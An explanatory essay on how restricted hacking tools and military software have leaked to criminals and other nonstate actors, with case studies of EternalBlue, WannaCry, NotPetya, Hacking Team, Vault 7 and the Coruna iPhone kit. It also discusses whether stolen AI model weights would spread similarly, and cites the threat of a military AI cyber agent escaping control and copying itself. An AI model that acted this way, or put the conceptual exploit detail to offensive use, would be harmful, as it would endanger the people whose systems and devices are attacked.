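# How Military and Proprietary Software Has Leaked to Nonstate Actors, and Whether AI Models Will Follow

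## What it means for software to leak, and what can stop it from being used

Governments and companies write a lot of software that they intend to keep to themselves, including programs for breaking into other people's computers, code that flies aircraft or steers weapons, engineering tools and, more recently, AI models. Such software leaks when a copy reaches someone the owner did not choose. What the new holder can do with the copy varies widely.

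On 14 April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Microsoft Says It Has Patched Leaked NSA Hacks* (Roberts, 2017) reports that the tools let intruders take over machines through flaws in Microsoft software. Four weeks later attackers used one of them, known as EternalBlue, to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their own files and demanded payment in Bitcoin. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) lists hospitals, businesses, governments and home users among the victims. The attackers needed nothing from the NSA beyond the published files, and they could target any Windows computer that lacked a recent update.

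Four years later the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, and with it some of the Black Hawk helicopters that the United States had given the Afghan air force. An analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, predicted that these "would break and they would not be able to fix them", in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2021). In September 2022 a Black Hawk crashed on a training flight in Kabul and killed three crew members (DW, *Taliban Black Hawk down in Kabul*, 2022). One crash is weak evidence about a fleet, and VOA noted in *Black Hawk Helicopter Crashes During Taliban Training Exercise, Killing 3* that outsiders did not know how many of the captured aircraft still worked, and that US forces had deliberately damaged some equipment. But a helicopter needs spare parts, mechanics and trained pilots for as long as anyone wants to fly it, whereas EternalBlue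 ran on hardware that its victims already owned and maintained.

### Code, exploits and payloads

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that other programmers can read and change. A compiler translates that text into a compiled program, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Someone who obtains only a leaked compiled program can run it, but must work backwards from the machine instructions to alter it much. If the source code leaks too, they can repair the program, extend it or adapt it to new targets.

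An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make a computer do something its owner did not allow, such as run a stranger's program. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet fixed it, and they use the same word for an exploit that depends on such a flaw. The exploit stops working on any machine that installs a patch, an update that closes the flaw. An exploit only gets the attacker in, and another part of the attack program, the payload, then steals files, spies or carries out sabotage.

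Attackers can easily separate an exploit from its payload, which helps to explain why a tool built for spies was useful to people with different aims. The makers of WannaCry took a modified version of EternalBlue and attached a payload that held data for ransom. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* reports that the security firm Proofpoint found someone had used the exploit before them, as early as April, to make infected computers mine the cryptocurrency Monero, possibly on a larger scale than WannaCry.

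### How restricted software gets out

The most familiar route is theft by an outsider who breaks into the owner's network and copies what is there. In 2015 an intruder did this to Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments, and exposed its source code, internal emails and customer list. *From the Shadows to the Headlines*, by the security company Trellix, covers this case and a decade of others.

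Insiders can take software more easily than outsiders because they already have access to it. Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defense contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Other insiders give the material away. Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, passed a large collection of the agency's hacking documentation to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it in 2017.

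Publication should count as a separate route because it changes who benefits. A buyer keeps a tool secret to have exclusive use of it, whereas a published tool reaches criminals, rival governments and defenders on the same day. After someone published the source code of FinFisher, another commercial spyware product, in 2014, security researchers used it to improve their detection of the spyware. Publication can also follow a leak by any other route. The Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tools, but nobody has established how they obtained them, and theories range from a foreign intelligence service to an insider.

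Software also changes hands when an army captures a vehicle or aircraft that contains it, though the army may not know how to extract the software or keep it running. In October 2014 a monitoring group reported that Islamic State had flown three captured Syrian fighter jets with the help of former Iraqi air force pilots. Syria's information minister then said that the Syrian air force had destroyed two of them on landing. The Times of Israel's *Syria claims it destroyed jets seized by Islamic State* treated the original report as unconfirmed. If the report was true, Islamic State flew the jets by recruiting people whom another government had trained.

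Licensed export begins with a lawful sale to an approved buyer, but the owner then has little say over what the buyer does with the goods or who takes them from the buyer. Hacking Team's customers included governments with a history of human-rights abuses, and customers of the Israeli company NSO Group used its Pegasus spyware against journalists, activists and diplomats. The Black Hawks also reached Afghanistan lawfully, as American military aid, before the Taliban captured them. Finally, piracy is the unlicensed copying of a program that is on sale. Criminals have done this with Cobalt Strike, which companies buy to test their own defences.

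Any list of known leaks overrepresents the conspicuous ones. Williams sold components privately for three years, and sales like his become known only if an investigator finds them. Russia's hacking tools have rarely surfaced in public, but Trellix raises the possibility that they have also leaked and the leaks stayed hidden.

### What stands between a copy and a capability

Hardware coupling is the dependence of software on a particular machine, sensor, chip or plant. A helicopter's flight software reads that helicopter's instruments and adjusts its controls, so it is useless when copied to a laptop. Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a robot weapon that escapes its owners' control can do only so much damage before it runs out of fuel or ammunition or needs maintenance, while a software agent can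 copy itself and strike without any of these. But the software agent still needs computers. Malicious programs get them by infecting their victims' machines, and a program too large for those machines would have to find computing power elsewhere.

Even with the right hardware, somebody has to make the software work as part of a larger system. The integration barrier is the people, data, organisation and labour this takes. *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018), a study of how states imitate one another's weapons, argues that modern weapons have become too complex for a rival to match easily through reverse engineering or cyber espionage. Its main recent example is China's effort to imitate American stealth fighters. If a state of that size struggles, a militia will struggle more. The comparison is limited, though, because the study concerns states trying to equal the best weapon in the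 world, and a criminal gang that wants a ransom doesn't need to do that.

Some of what experts know is never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, called this tacit knowledge, which resides in people and not in words, equations or diagrams. They argued that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the world would in a qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. A leak of documents or code can carry only explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy.

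The US nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, had this problem with Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76 warhead and had last made in the 1980s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Work at a small pilot plant showed that certain techniques had a marked effect on quality. In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches, and a crash effort to solve them missed the deadline. The first refurbished warhead came a year late, at an extra cost of $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of that on the production problems and the rest on developing a substitute material and keeping an assembly plant on standby.

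In answers posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied having lost the knowledge and said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. But it conceded that retirements had complicated rebuilding the capability from scratch. Either way, the agency found Fogbank hard to reproduce even with its own laboratories and budget, and a thief would start with less.

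Leaked software can also stop working. Exploits usually stop working because of a patch, and EternalBlue was patched before it leaked. The security technologist Schneier explains in *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities* that the NSA alerted Microsoft once it realised that the Shadow Brokers had the tool. Microsoft issued its update on 14 March 2017, a month before the exploit was published and two months before WannaCry, so EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day when criminals and governments could first download it. It did its damage on machines whose owners had not installed the update. A patch therefore reduces the number of vulnerable machines over time but does not protect all of them.

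Physical equipment quickly becomes unusable without maintenance. American maintenance contractors left Afghanistan in May and June 2021. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force* quotes a former senior Afghan officer who told US investigators that 60 per cent of the Black Hawks were grounded within months. The Taliban had not yet taken Kabul, and the pilots and crews were still those the Americans had trained.

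The remaining barrier is the law. Exporters of sensitive software need a government licence, and most national rules follow the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among a few dozen states on which goods to control. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says a licence is typically necessary for software "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. Software in the public domain is generally exempt. Enforcement is difficult because files cross borders without passing through customs, and authorities may need digital forensics to prove that a transfer took place. In the Williams case, the contractor meant to sell its software only to the US government and selected allies. A judge sent Williams to prison for 87 months in February 2026, but by then the broker had had the components for some time, and the sentence could not disable them.

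### Four questions to ask of a leak

How much a leak mattered depends on what got out, who obtained it, whether it ran without the maker's hardware and people, and what harm followed. These questions are easy to confuse, and the Williams case helps show how they differ.

Eight components got out, which is less than a finished attack program. They went to a broker that advertises itself as a reseller to various customers, including the Russian government. The contracts are a clue to whether the components ran without their makers. The broker agreed to periodic payments for follow-on support, so it evidently expected to need help after delivery, or at least thought help worth paying for. The Justice Department puts the contractor's loss at $35 million. A prosecutor said the tools "would have allowed" Russia to get into millions of devices, but the department's announcement does not identify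 any device that anyone broke into with them.

Leaks that led to nothing are also evidence. WannaCry alone would suggest that restricted software is as dangerous when outsiders have it as when its owner does, and the helicopters alone would suggest the opposite.

### Why state hackers belong in a separate column

A nonstate actor is a criminal group, an armed group, a company or an individual that does not act as part of a government. In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an attacker fits this definition. WannaCry looked like ordinary crime because it demanded ransoms from whoever it hit. But in 2018, US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over the attack. They alleged that he belonged to a government-sponsored team that security researchers call the Lazarus Group, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged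 With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The charges do not prove this, but if the prosecutors are right, the most famous misuse of a leaked hacking tool is evidence of what a government's team could do with it, and much weaker evidence of what a gang could do.

Trellix writes that both states and cybercriminals reused EternalBlue, but its examples, WannaCry and the destructive NotPetya attack, both from 2017, support only the claim about states. Prosecutors attribute WannaCry to North Korea, and Trellix itself connects NotPetya with Russian military intelligence officers. The Monero mining that Proofpoint found is better evidence of criminal use, although a financial motive does not prove that the attackers were private. In the complaint against Park, prosecutors also accuse the North Korean team behind WannaCry of stealing $81 million from Bangladesh Bank.

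Other cases fall between state and nonstate. A private broker may buy a tool from a thief and sell it to a ministry. An armed group may handle advanced weapons only because a sponsoring government supplies the parts and instructors, in which case its success reflects the sponsor's abilities as much as its own. The Taliban were an insurgent movement when they seized the helicopters, but were governing from Kabul by the time one crashed. They had trouble even with a state's money and territory, so their case is stronger evidence that helicopters are difficult to use than a small militia's failure would be.

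### Model weights and the open question about AI

Current AI models consist mainly of numbers, called model weights, which set how strongly each part of the model influences the others. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model as it processes large amounts of data. SIPRI describes the trained weights as essentially the model's knowledge. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. It takes far less computing than training, though the largest models still need several expensive chips just to hold the weights in memory. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

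In some respects a stolen model would resemble EternalBlue more than a Black Hawk. A thief can copy the file perfectly, and patching other people's computers would not disable the copy. By the time training ends, the developers have already applied much of their skill, including skill they never wrote down. The thief would also avoid large costs. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* (2025) lists skilled people, research computing and good data among these costs, and concludes that ready-made foundation models, which are general-purpose and adaptable, have lowered the barrier to military AI for states with smaller economies.

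A model needs chips that most people's computers lack, and its output still has to be put to use. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, says AI tools made purely of software are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones, but expects them to meet technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems too. Carnegie has armies and governments in mind, whereas a criminal group has less money, fewer specialists and usually a more modest aim. It is unclear whether the need for chips and the work of integration would hold back such a group once it had a model's weights. Both obstacles may shrink as hardware gets cheaper and models become able to do more of the integration work themselves.

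## The leaked hacking tools of the NSA, the CIA and Hacking Team

The Shadow Brokers first appeared in August 2016, eight months before they published EternalBlue. They said they had hacked the Equation Group, the security industry's name for a hacking team that most researchers believe belongs to the NSA, and they tried to auction its tools. No bidder met their price. *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, by De Tomas Colatin, gives two theories of how the files got out. Someone may have broken into a server the NSA used to launch attacks, or an NSA employee may have mistakenly left the tools exposed on a remote computer.

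The group gave away some tools as samples. One of these, EXTRABACON, attacked Cisco networking equipment. The stolen files reportedly dated from 2013, but outsiders soon altered EXTRABACON to work on newer versions of Cisco's software.

### The April 2017 release

On 8 April 2017, less than four weeks after Microsoft's patch of 14 March, the Shadow Brokers published the password to an encrypted archive from 2016, which held tools for attacking Linux and other Unix systems. On 14 April, Good Friday, they released three more archives. One held Windows exploits, another held a kit for building and controlling malicious programs, and the third held notes from operations against Middle Eastern financial institutions. The security company mnemonic (2017) kept a dated log of what followed.

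Much of the material was outdated. According to mnemonic, the files seemed to come from 2013 or earlier and included nothing ready to use against Windows 10. Many exploits were for products that few people still ran, such as old versions of the Solaris operating system and the Lotus cc:Mail server.

But the release also included FuzzBunch, a program that put 13 exploits behind a single interface. It worked much like Metasploit, a free package that security testers and criminals already knew. It came with documentation on how to stay hidden inside a network, delete single entries from log files and change the timestamps on files. So the NSA's programmers had done a good deal of the integration work before anyone stole the tools. A newcomer still needed targets and a payload, but neither was hard to find.

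### Why EternalBlue could spread by itself

Windows computers share files and printers through a service called SMB. EternalBlue sends this service malformed requests that cause a memory-handling error, which lets the attacker run any code on the computer. The attacker needs no password, and the victim does not have to do anything, such as open an attachment or visit a website.

That made the exploit suitable for a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. An infected computer could look for others running the same service, use EternalBlue to break into them and start the process again from each one, whereas an exploit in an email attachment spreads only as fast as people open it.

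Potential targets were also very common. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) points out that SMB is often on by default. In CyberScoop's *Leaked NSA tools, now infecting over 200,000 machines, will be weaponized*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the flaws "core Windows issues, shipped with [the operating system], remotely exploitable, unauthenticated". Beaumont put a vulnerable machine on the internet as bait, and somebody infected it within 15 minutes.

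The number of vulnerable machines is less clear. On 21 April the testing company Below0Day found about 5.2 million computers whose SMB service was reachable from the internet. SC Magazine called all of them vulnerable, which is an overestimate because reachable computers may well have been patched. Dan Tentler, who ran the security firm Phobos Group, estimated that attackers had infected 200,000 to 300,000 machines, about a fifth of those vulnerable. His figures imply between 1 and 1.5 million vulnerable machines on the open internet. Scans from outside miss computers inside company networks, where a worm can do much of its damage.

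### Counting the DoublePulsar infections

Attackers who broke in with EternalBlue usually installed another NSA tool, DoublePulsar. It is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker return to a machine and run more code on it. DoublePulsar accepts only three commands, which check that it is present, run code, and remove it. Anyone could send the first command, so researchers could scan the internet and count infected machines. Their counts in the four weeks before WannaCry ranged from 15,000 to more than 400,000.

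| Date in 2017 | Who counted | Infected machines |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Below0Day | 30,626 |
| 20 April | A scan with the search engine Shodan | about 15,000 |
| 21 April | Below0Day | 56,586 |
| 21 April | BinaryEdge | 106,410 |
| 24 April | BinaryEdge | 183,107 |
| 26 April | BinaryEdge | more than 344,000 |
| Before 12 May | Check Point Research | more than 400,000 |

The often-quoted figures of 200,000 and 400,000 DoublePulsar infections differ mostly because they refer to different dates. The lower figure dates from about 25 April, when infections were rising by some 25,000 a day. By the next day, BinaryEdge, a Swiss company, had already counted more than 344,000, according to Below0Day's *DoublePulsar Global Implants* (2017).

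The remaining differences between the counts come from method. On 21 April BinaryEdge found nearly twice as many infections as Below0Day did. Scans are slow and miss machines, and the number of infections changes while they run. Check Point gave no date or method for its figure, so it may be a running total of every machine ever infected, whereas the scans counted machines infected at one time. DoublePulsar stays only in a computer's memory and disappears on a restart, so a running total would be larger than a scan's count.

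Check Point did not know whether one attacker or many had planted these backdoors. The counts therefore show how easy the tools were to use at scale, but are little evidence of how many groups had learned to use them.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry appeared on 12 May. It entered computers through EternalBlue, installed DoublePulsar and then loaded its ransomware, spreading to up to 10,000 computers an hour according to Columbia SIPA (2022). Once running, the program first tried to contact a certain web address and shut down if it got an answer. A researcher who blogs as MalwareTech registered the address, which stopped most new infections. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) gives 416,989 connections to that address by 19 May, almost all from infections that this check had stopped. One computer can make several connections, so this is not a count of infected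 computers.

The North Korean team that US prosecutors blame for WannaCry had also written two earlier versions of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Neither caused a worldwide outbreak. The third, which used EternalBlue, reached more than 150 countries. The team already had skills, money and a ransomware program, but it had no way to make the program spread on that scale until EternalBlue leaked in April 2017.

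The leak explains less of NotPetya, which struck on 27 June. The attackers first tampered with software that Ukraine's government required businesses to use for tax reporting. NotPetya then spread through company networks using EternalBlue and Mimikatz, a free tool that extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory. Mimikatz let the attackers reach machines that had Microsoft's patch, an ability that Columbia SIPA considers the feature that made NotPetya so dangerous. It looked like ransomware, but its purpose was to paralyse Ukrainian banks, firms and government offices. It also reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries.

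The US and British governments blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, a step that *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) called unusual. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and alleged that four of them had developed parts of NotPetya. The officers have not been tried, and *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) notes that the charges are only accusations. If prosecutors are right, the team could write its own destructive code and hijack another company's software, so it would probably have done serious harm in Ukraine even without the NSA's exploit.

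### What the two attacks cost

The usual figure for losses from the WannaCry attack is $4 billion. It comes from Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk. CBS News' *"WannaCry" ransomware attack losses could reach $4 billion* (2017) presents it as a forecast of what losses might reach, alongside others' predictions of hundreds of millions. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, later wrote that the attack "cost billions", according to Fortune's *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). American prosecutors spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars, "if not billions".

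Britain's health department estimated that the attack cost the National Health Service £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost output and £73 million for restoring data and systems. Computer Weekly reports that it disrupted a third of NHS trusts and led to the cancellation of more than 19,000 appointments. The department called its estimate rough, but it was at least an attempt to add up the losses of a real organisation.

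The standard estimate of the damage from NotPetya is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Bossert confirmed to Wired, in a passage that the blogger Xanni (2018) reproduces. Prosecutors counted almost $1 billion in losses at just three victims: a FedEx subsidiary, a large American drug manufacturer and Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley's staff could not use critical computer systems, including those for surgery and radiology, for about a week.

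Some of NotPetya's cost fell on firms it never infected. In Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), three Federal Reserve economists compared customers of the companies NotPetya hit with similar firms that did not depend on those companies. The customers' profitability fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the other firms, and by more for those with few alternative suppliers. These customers used cash and bank credit to get through the disruption, and did not cut investment or jobs.

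*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) gathers 93 published estimates for 24 large cyber attacks and outages since 1998, and none of them inspires much confidence. All three sources for WannaCry put its cost at $4 billion, so they are probably repeating one estimate. For NotPetya, RAND Corporation researchers estimated $3 billion to $57 billion. Johansmeyer sets this range aside as extreme and is left with $8 billion to $10 billion, but the lower figure matches one that Johansmeyer had given off the cuff at an insurance workshop. It seems safe to say that each attack cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that NotPetya cost more than WannaCry, but the exact totals, though often repeated, are much less reliable.

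### What criminals did with the same tools

Criminals used the leaked exploits before either government did. On 16 April, two days after the release, mnemonic saw attackers using them to distribute ransomware. Between 24 April and 2 May, criminals also began secretly mining the cryptocurrency Monero with a program named Adylkuzz. Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes how they used the NSA's exploit to install it. The victim's computer did the calculations that earned Monero for the attacker, and the victim may have noticed only that the machine had become slow.

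Adylkuzz also shut down SMB on each machine it infected, to keep competitors out. Proofpoint researcher Kafeine suggested that this may have limited WannaCry's spread, according to SC Magazine's *Cryptocurrency miner Adylkuzz attack could be bigger than WannaCry*.

More programs followed within weeks. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found that Uiwix and EternalRocks were also using EternalBlue and DoublePulsar. EternalRocks combined several of the leaked tools and took control of machines for later use. In April 2018 the security firm ESET saw a new peak in EternalBlue attacks, which it thought might come from a ransomware campaign called Satan. Windows Report's *Windows 10 is still vulnerable to EternalBlue, the stolen NSA exploit* quotes ESET as saying that criminals were also still using the exploit to spread hidden cryptocurrency miners.

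Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* reports that security software detected WannaCry more often than all other ransomware families combined in the first half of 2019. These detections mostly reflect neglected computers rather than new criminal activity, because a worm keeps trying to spread from any infected machine that nobody has cleaned. A detection also often means that the software blocked the worm.

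RansomHub provides better evidence on this point because it was a criminal business, whose affiliates encrypted victims' files and stole copies for extra leverage. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* reproduces a list, from a 2024 advisory by US agencies, of nine flaws that the group had exploited, including the one behind EternalBlue. So a gang with no known link to a state was still exploiting that flaw seven years after the patch. But the group also used the other eight flaws, phishing and password guessing, so it didn't depend on EternalBlue, and most of its 210 or more victims would probably have been victims anyway.

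In April 2017 Beaumont predicted that the tools would work for another decade, and a Kaspersky researcher said they would work for more than five years. Both forecasts look reasonable so far.

### Hacking Team, 2015

The Hacking Team leak had already shown how quickly criminals could adopt a spy tool. On 5 July 2015 the intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files, including an exploit for a zero-day in Adobe Flash, the browser add-on that then played much of the web's video and animation. Within days criminals had added the exploit to Angler, Neutrino and Nuclear, three of the leading exploit kits. An exploit kit is a program, usually rented, that runs on a website, checks each visitor's browser for weaknesses and attacks with an exploit that matches.

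Exploit kits made this speed possible. Their operators already had hacked websites, paying customers and payloads, so they only needed to add one more exploit. This took almost no extra work because people had already spent years building that infrastructure for other reasons.

Adobe issued a patch on 8 July. Flash, like SMB, ran on a huge number of computers, but the exploit could not spread from machine to machine because victims had to visit a malicious page. No outbreak on the scale of WannaCry followed. Chinese state hackers, including a group known as APT3, also used the exploit that month.

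Outsiders were slower to use Hacking Team's spyware. In 2020, five years after the leak, Kaspersky's researchers described a campaign against diplomats and non-governmental organisations in which the attackers reused the company's code for hiding in firmware, the software that runs before a computer's operating system starts. The attackers had to adapt the code and find their own way onto the machines, and they targeted particular people.

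### Vault 7, 2017

WikiLeaks began publishing the CIA's files on 7 March 2017 under the name Vault 7, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue. It published mostly manuals, notes and pages from an internal website, and held back most of the code for the working tools.

Cisco's staff read the leaked CIA documents and found a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches, which the company then warned customers about. Outside attackers seem to have gained much less from the leak. The known exception involves Hive, a system through which CIA operators controlled programs they had planted on other people's machines. WikiLeaks published its source code in November 2017, and in January 2023 researchers at the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 reported that unidentified attackers were using an altered version. Hive does not break into machines, so the attackers had installed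 it through a separate flaw in another manufacturer's network equipment.

Joshua Schulte received a 40-year sentence in February 2024 for the Vault 7 leak and for possessing images of child sexual abuse. The CIA maintained that the leak had gravely damaged its operations, and that may well be true. But there is much more evidence that the agency lost the use of its tools than that outsiders gained the use of them.

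### Why the leaks turned out so differently

The obvious explanation is that the Shadow Brokers and Hacking Team's intruder published working programs, while WikiLeaks published descriptions. Someone with only a manual must still write the tool, and a person skilled enough to do that may not need the manual. Hive supports this explanation because it is the CIA tool whose source code was published and the one that later turned up in an attack.

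Working code cannot be the whole explanation, because most of what the Shadow Brokers published also worked, yet only a few exploits for SMB caused worldwide outbreaks. The same people released the exploits for Solaris, Lotus and Windows on nearly the same days, with similar documentation, so the difference most likely came from the target. SMB ran on a vast number of computers, and an attacker could reach it without a password or a mistake by the victim.

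Some of the CIA's tools would have been a poor fit for criminals even if they had the code. Weeping Angel, for example, turned a Samsung television into a listening device, and an operative had to install it from a USB stick. An intelligence agency can send someone into a room to do that, but the method would not work for a gang that wants to reach thousands of victims quickly.

Vault 7 may also have been little used partly because of its timing. Anyone looking for a free government hacking tool in the spring of 2017 soon had EternalBlue, and had little reason to rebuild something from the CIA's notes. We can't know how people would have used those notes if EternalBlue hadn't leaked that spring.

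### Chinese state hackers who had the tools first

At least two Chinese espionage groups had NSA exploits before the Shadow Brokers published them. The first to become publicly known was Buckeye (Symantec's name for APT3), which had picked up Hacking Team's Flash exploit in 2015.

Symantec's *Buckeye* traces the Buckeye group's use of DoublePulsar to 31 March 2016, more than a year before the April 2017 release. The group attacked a target in Hong Kong and, an hour later, an educational institution in Belgium. It delivered the backdoor with its own tool, Bemstour, which combined two flaws, both zero-days at the time. The NSA's tools also used one of them. The other does not appear in the leaked exploits, and Symantec believes it was Buckeye's own zero-day.

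Symantec does not know how Buckeye got DoublePulsar. The group's version differed from the one the Shadow Brokers later published and seemed to be newer, with code for more recent editions of Windows. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, which suggests that it had only a few of the tools. Symantec thinks the group most likely recorded the network traffic of an NSA attack and rebuilt the tools from it. It considers theft from a poorly secured server or a leak by an insider less likely.

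The other group is APT31. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) of Check Point examined an exploit that Microsoft had attributed to APT31 and patched in March 2017. The exploit raises an intruder's privileges on a Windows computer they have already entered. Itkin and Cohen noticed that it collected many details about the victim's version of Windows but used only three of them. They searched for other programs that contained its unusual table of settings and found the NSA's tools in the Shadow Brokers' release. They concluded that APT31 had copied an NSA exploit, EpMe, in 2014 and had used the copy, which they call Jian, since at least 2015.

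They argue that recorded traffic cannot explain Jian and that APT31 had the actual files, in versions for both 32-bit and 64-bit computers. Employees of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin caught the exploit and reported it to Microsoft, which suggests that the hackers had used an American tool against an American target.

Both groups were state hackers with skills of their own. Buckeye, for example, built its delivery tool, improved it within six months and supplied a zero-day. Both also showed restraint. Buckeye had DoublePulsar for a year and used it on a handful of organisations, apparently to steal information. Within twelve days of its publication, the backdoor was on more than 344,000 machines. Once a tool is public, attackers no longer need to limit its use to keep it secret, and they have to hurry before people install the patch.

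### Should agencies disclose the flaws they find?

An agency that discovers a flaw can tell the software's maker, who will fix it for everyone, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. The NSA kept the SMB flaws secret until it learned that others had its tools. If mnemonic's dating of the files is right, the NSA had held at least some of its exploits for close to four years.

Microsoft argued after WannaCry that governments should report software flaws to the makers instead of stockpiling them. The argument rests on the idea that an agency can't be sure of keeping a flaw secret. Its files can be stolen or leaked, as the NSA's were. It also exposes a tool each time it uses one, which may be how the hacking group Buckeye learned of the NSA's. Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) adds that once one outsider uses a tool or its underlying flaw, others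 can do the same. While the NSA kept the flaw secret, Microsoft's customers, including American companies, were open to an attack that the US government knew about.

Opponents of disclosure argue that agencies collect valuable intelligence with these flaws, and that a government that discloses them cannot be sure its rivals will do the same. Disclosure also protects fewer people than it seems to, because many machines go unpatched, as many of those hit by WannaCry had. CyberScoop reported that the most exploited flaw of both 2015 and 2016 was one that Stuxnet, a program built to sabotage an Iranian nuclear plant, had made famous in 2010.

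I think that last point is weaker than it looks. A patch in 2013 would have been included in every copy of Windows sold afterward, and many of the machines that WannaCry hit would have been replaced or updated by 2017. Criminals would still have attacked the vulnerable machines that remained, but a worm spreads quickly only when many of the machines it can reach are vulnerable.

Officials from several US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to weigh whether to disclose each software flaw or keep it secret. After the leak, the Trump administration took steps to make the process more transparent, as The Hill reported in December 2017, but the government still decides case by case.

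A rule requiring the NSA to disclose every flaw it found would have solved only part of the problem. DoublePulsar, FuzzBunch and the notes on avoiding detection are not flaws in anyone's product, so there was nothing to report, and mnemonic thought these tools might have the most severe effects in the long run. The NSA also could not have reported flaws that others had found, such as Buckeye's own zero-day. Microsoft patched that flaw in March 2019, six months after Symantec reported it, and someone compiled a new copy of Bemstour eleven days after the patch.

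## Coruna and DarkSword: iPhone exploits that changed hands

Criminals got the NSA's tools because the Shadow Brokers published them. Coruna, a set of iPhone exploits, reached criminals in 2025, apparently through private deals and without any known publication. Google's threat researchers found it three times that year, with a different user each time.

### Three users in one year

Researchers first saw the Coruna exploits in February 2025, when they captured parts of an attack by a customer of a surveillance company, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026). Google has not named the customer or the company. The exploits ran inside a framework the researchers had not seen before, written in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages.

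That summer the same framework appeared on a server, and many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops and industrial equipment suppliers, were invisibly loading content from it. The server sent the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google calls the group responsible UNC6353 and suspects it of spying for Russia.

At the end of the year, the researchers found the framework on a very large set of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. They attribute the sites to UNC6691, a financially motivated group operating from China. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that opened them, regardless of location. One posed as a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to come back on an Apple device. In at least one case, the group had put online the debug version, which developers use for testing, and this let the researchers read the exploits' internal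 code names and the framework's own name, Coruna.

### How the kit works

A web page normally can't do much to an iPhone, because iOS confines the browser and restricts what code may run. To take over the whole phone, an attacker needs a chain, a series of exploits that each get past a different defence. Coruna contained 23 exploits, which made up five full chains. Five attack the browser's memory, and five get around pointer authentication, a check for tampering with the addresses a program uses. Two break out of the browser's confinement, six help take over the kernel at the core of the operating system, and five defeat another protection against code Apple has not approved. Together they cover iOS 13.0, released in September 2019, to iOS 17.2.1, released in December 2023.

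No single exploit works across that range. One of the browser exploits works only on iOS 15.2 to 15.5. The framework checks that the device is a real iPhone, reads its model and iOS version, and loads the exploits that fit. It stops if the owner is browsing privately or has switched on Lockdown Mode, Apple's optional high-security setting. The makers also documented the exploits at length, in what Google describes as native English.

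### What the thieves kept and what they replaced

UNC6691 used the same exploits as the two groups before it. Its payload had few of the functions Google expects from a surveillance company, so somebody had probably replaced the original. The payload reads QR codes in the phone's pictures and searches the owner's notes for terms such as "backup phrase" and "bank account". A backup phrase is a list of words that restores a cryptocurrency wallet, so anyone who has it can empty the wallet.

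Separate modules target particular apps. Google lists 18, including the wallets MetaMask and Phantom. The payload fetches its list of modules from a server, so the operators can add a module without changing the exploits. The modules' log messages are in Chinese, and Google thinks a language model may have written some of the comments.

This is direct evidence about the integration barrier. The difficult part was making 23 exploits work together on many phone models, and the makers had already done that. UNC6691 needed fake websites, servers and a program that looks for wallets, which online thieves were already producing. It did not have to be careful, since the debug version presumably infected phones just as well.

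But nobody outside the deal knows what came with the kit. A seller may have helped the group set it up, and someone else may have written the payload. Coruna therefore shows that criminals can operate a finished kit, but not whether they could have done so without help.

The phone security company iVerify, which had been tracking Coruna independently, called the case the first publicly observed mass exploitation of iOS, according to SecurityWeek. iVerify's *Coruna Exploit* (2026) also describes it as the first time criminals had obtained a tool developed by a state. That can only be true of phones, because criminals were using EternalBlue to mine cryptocurrency in 2017.

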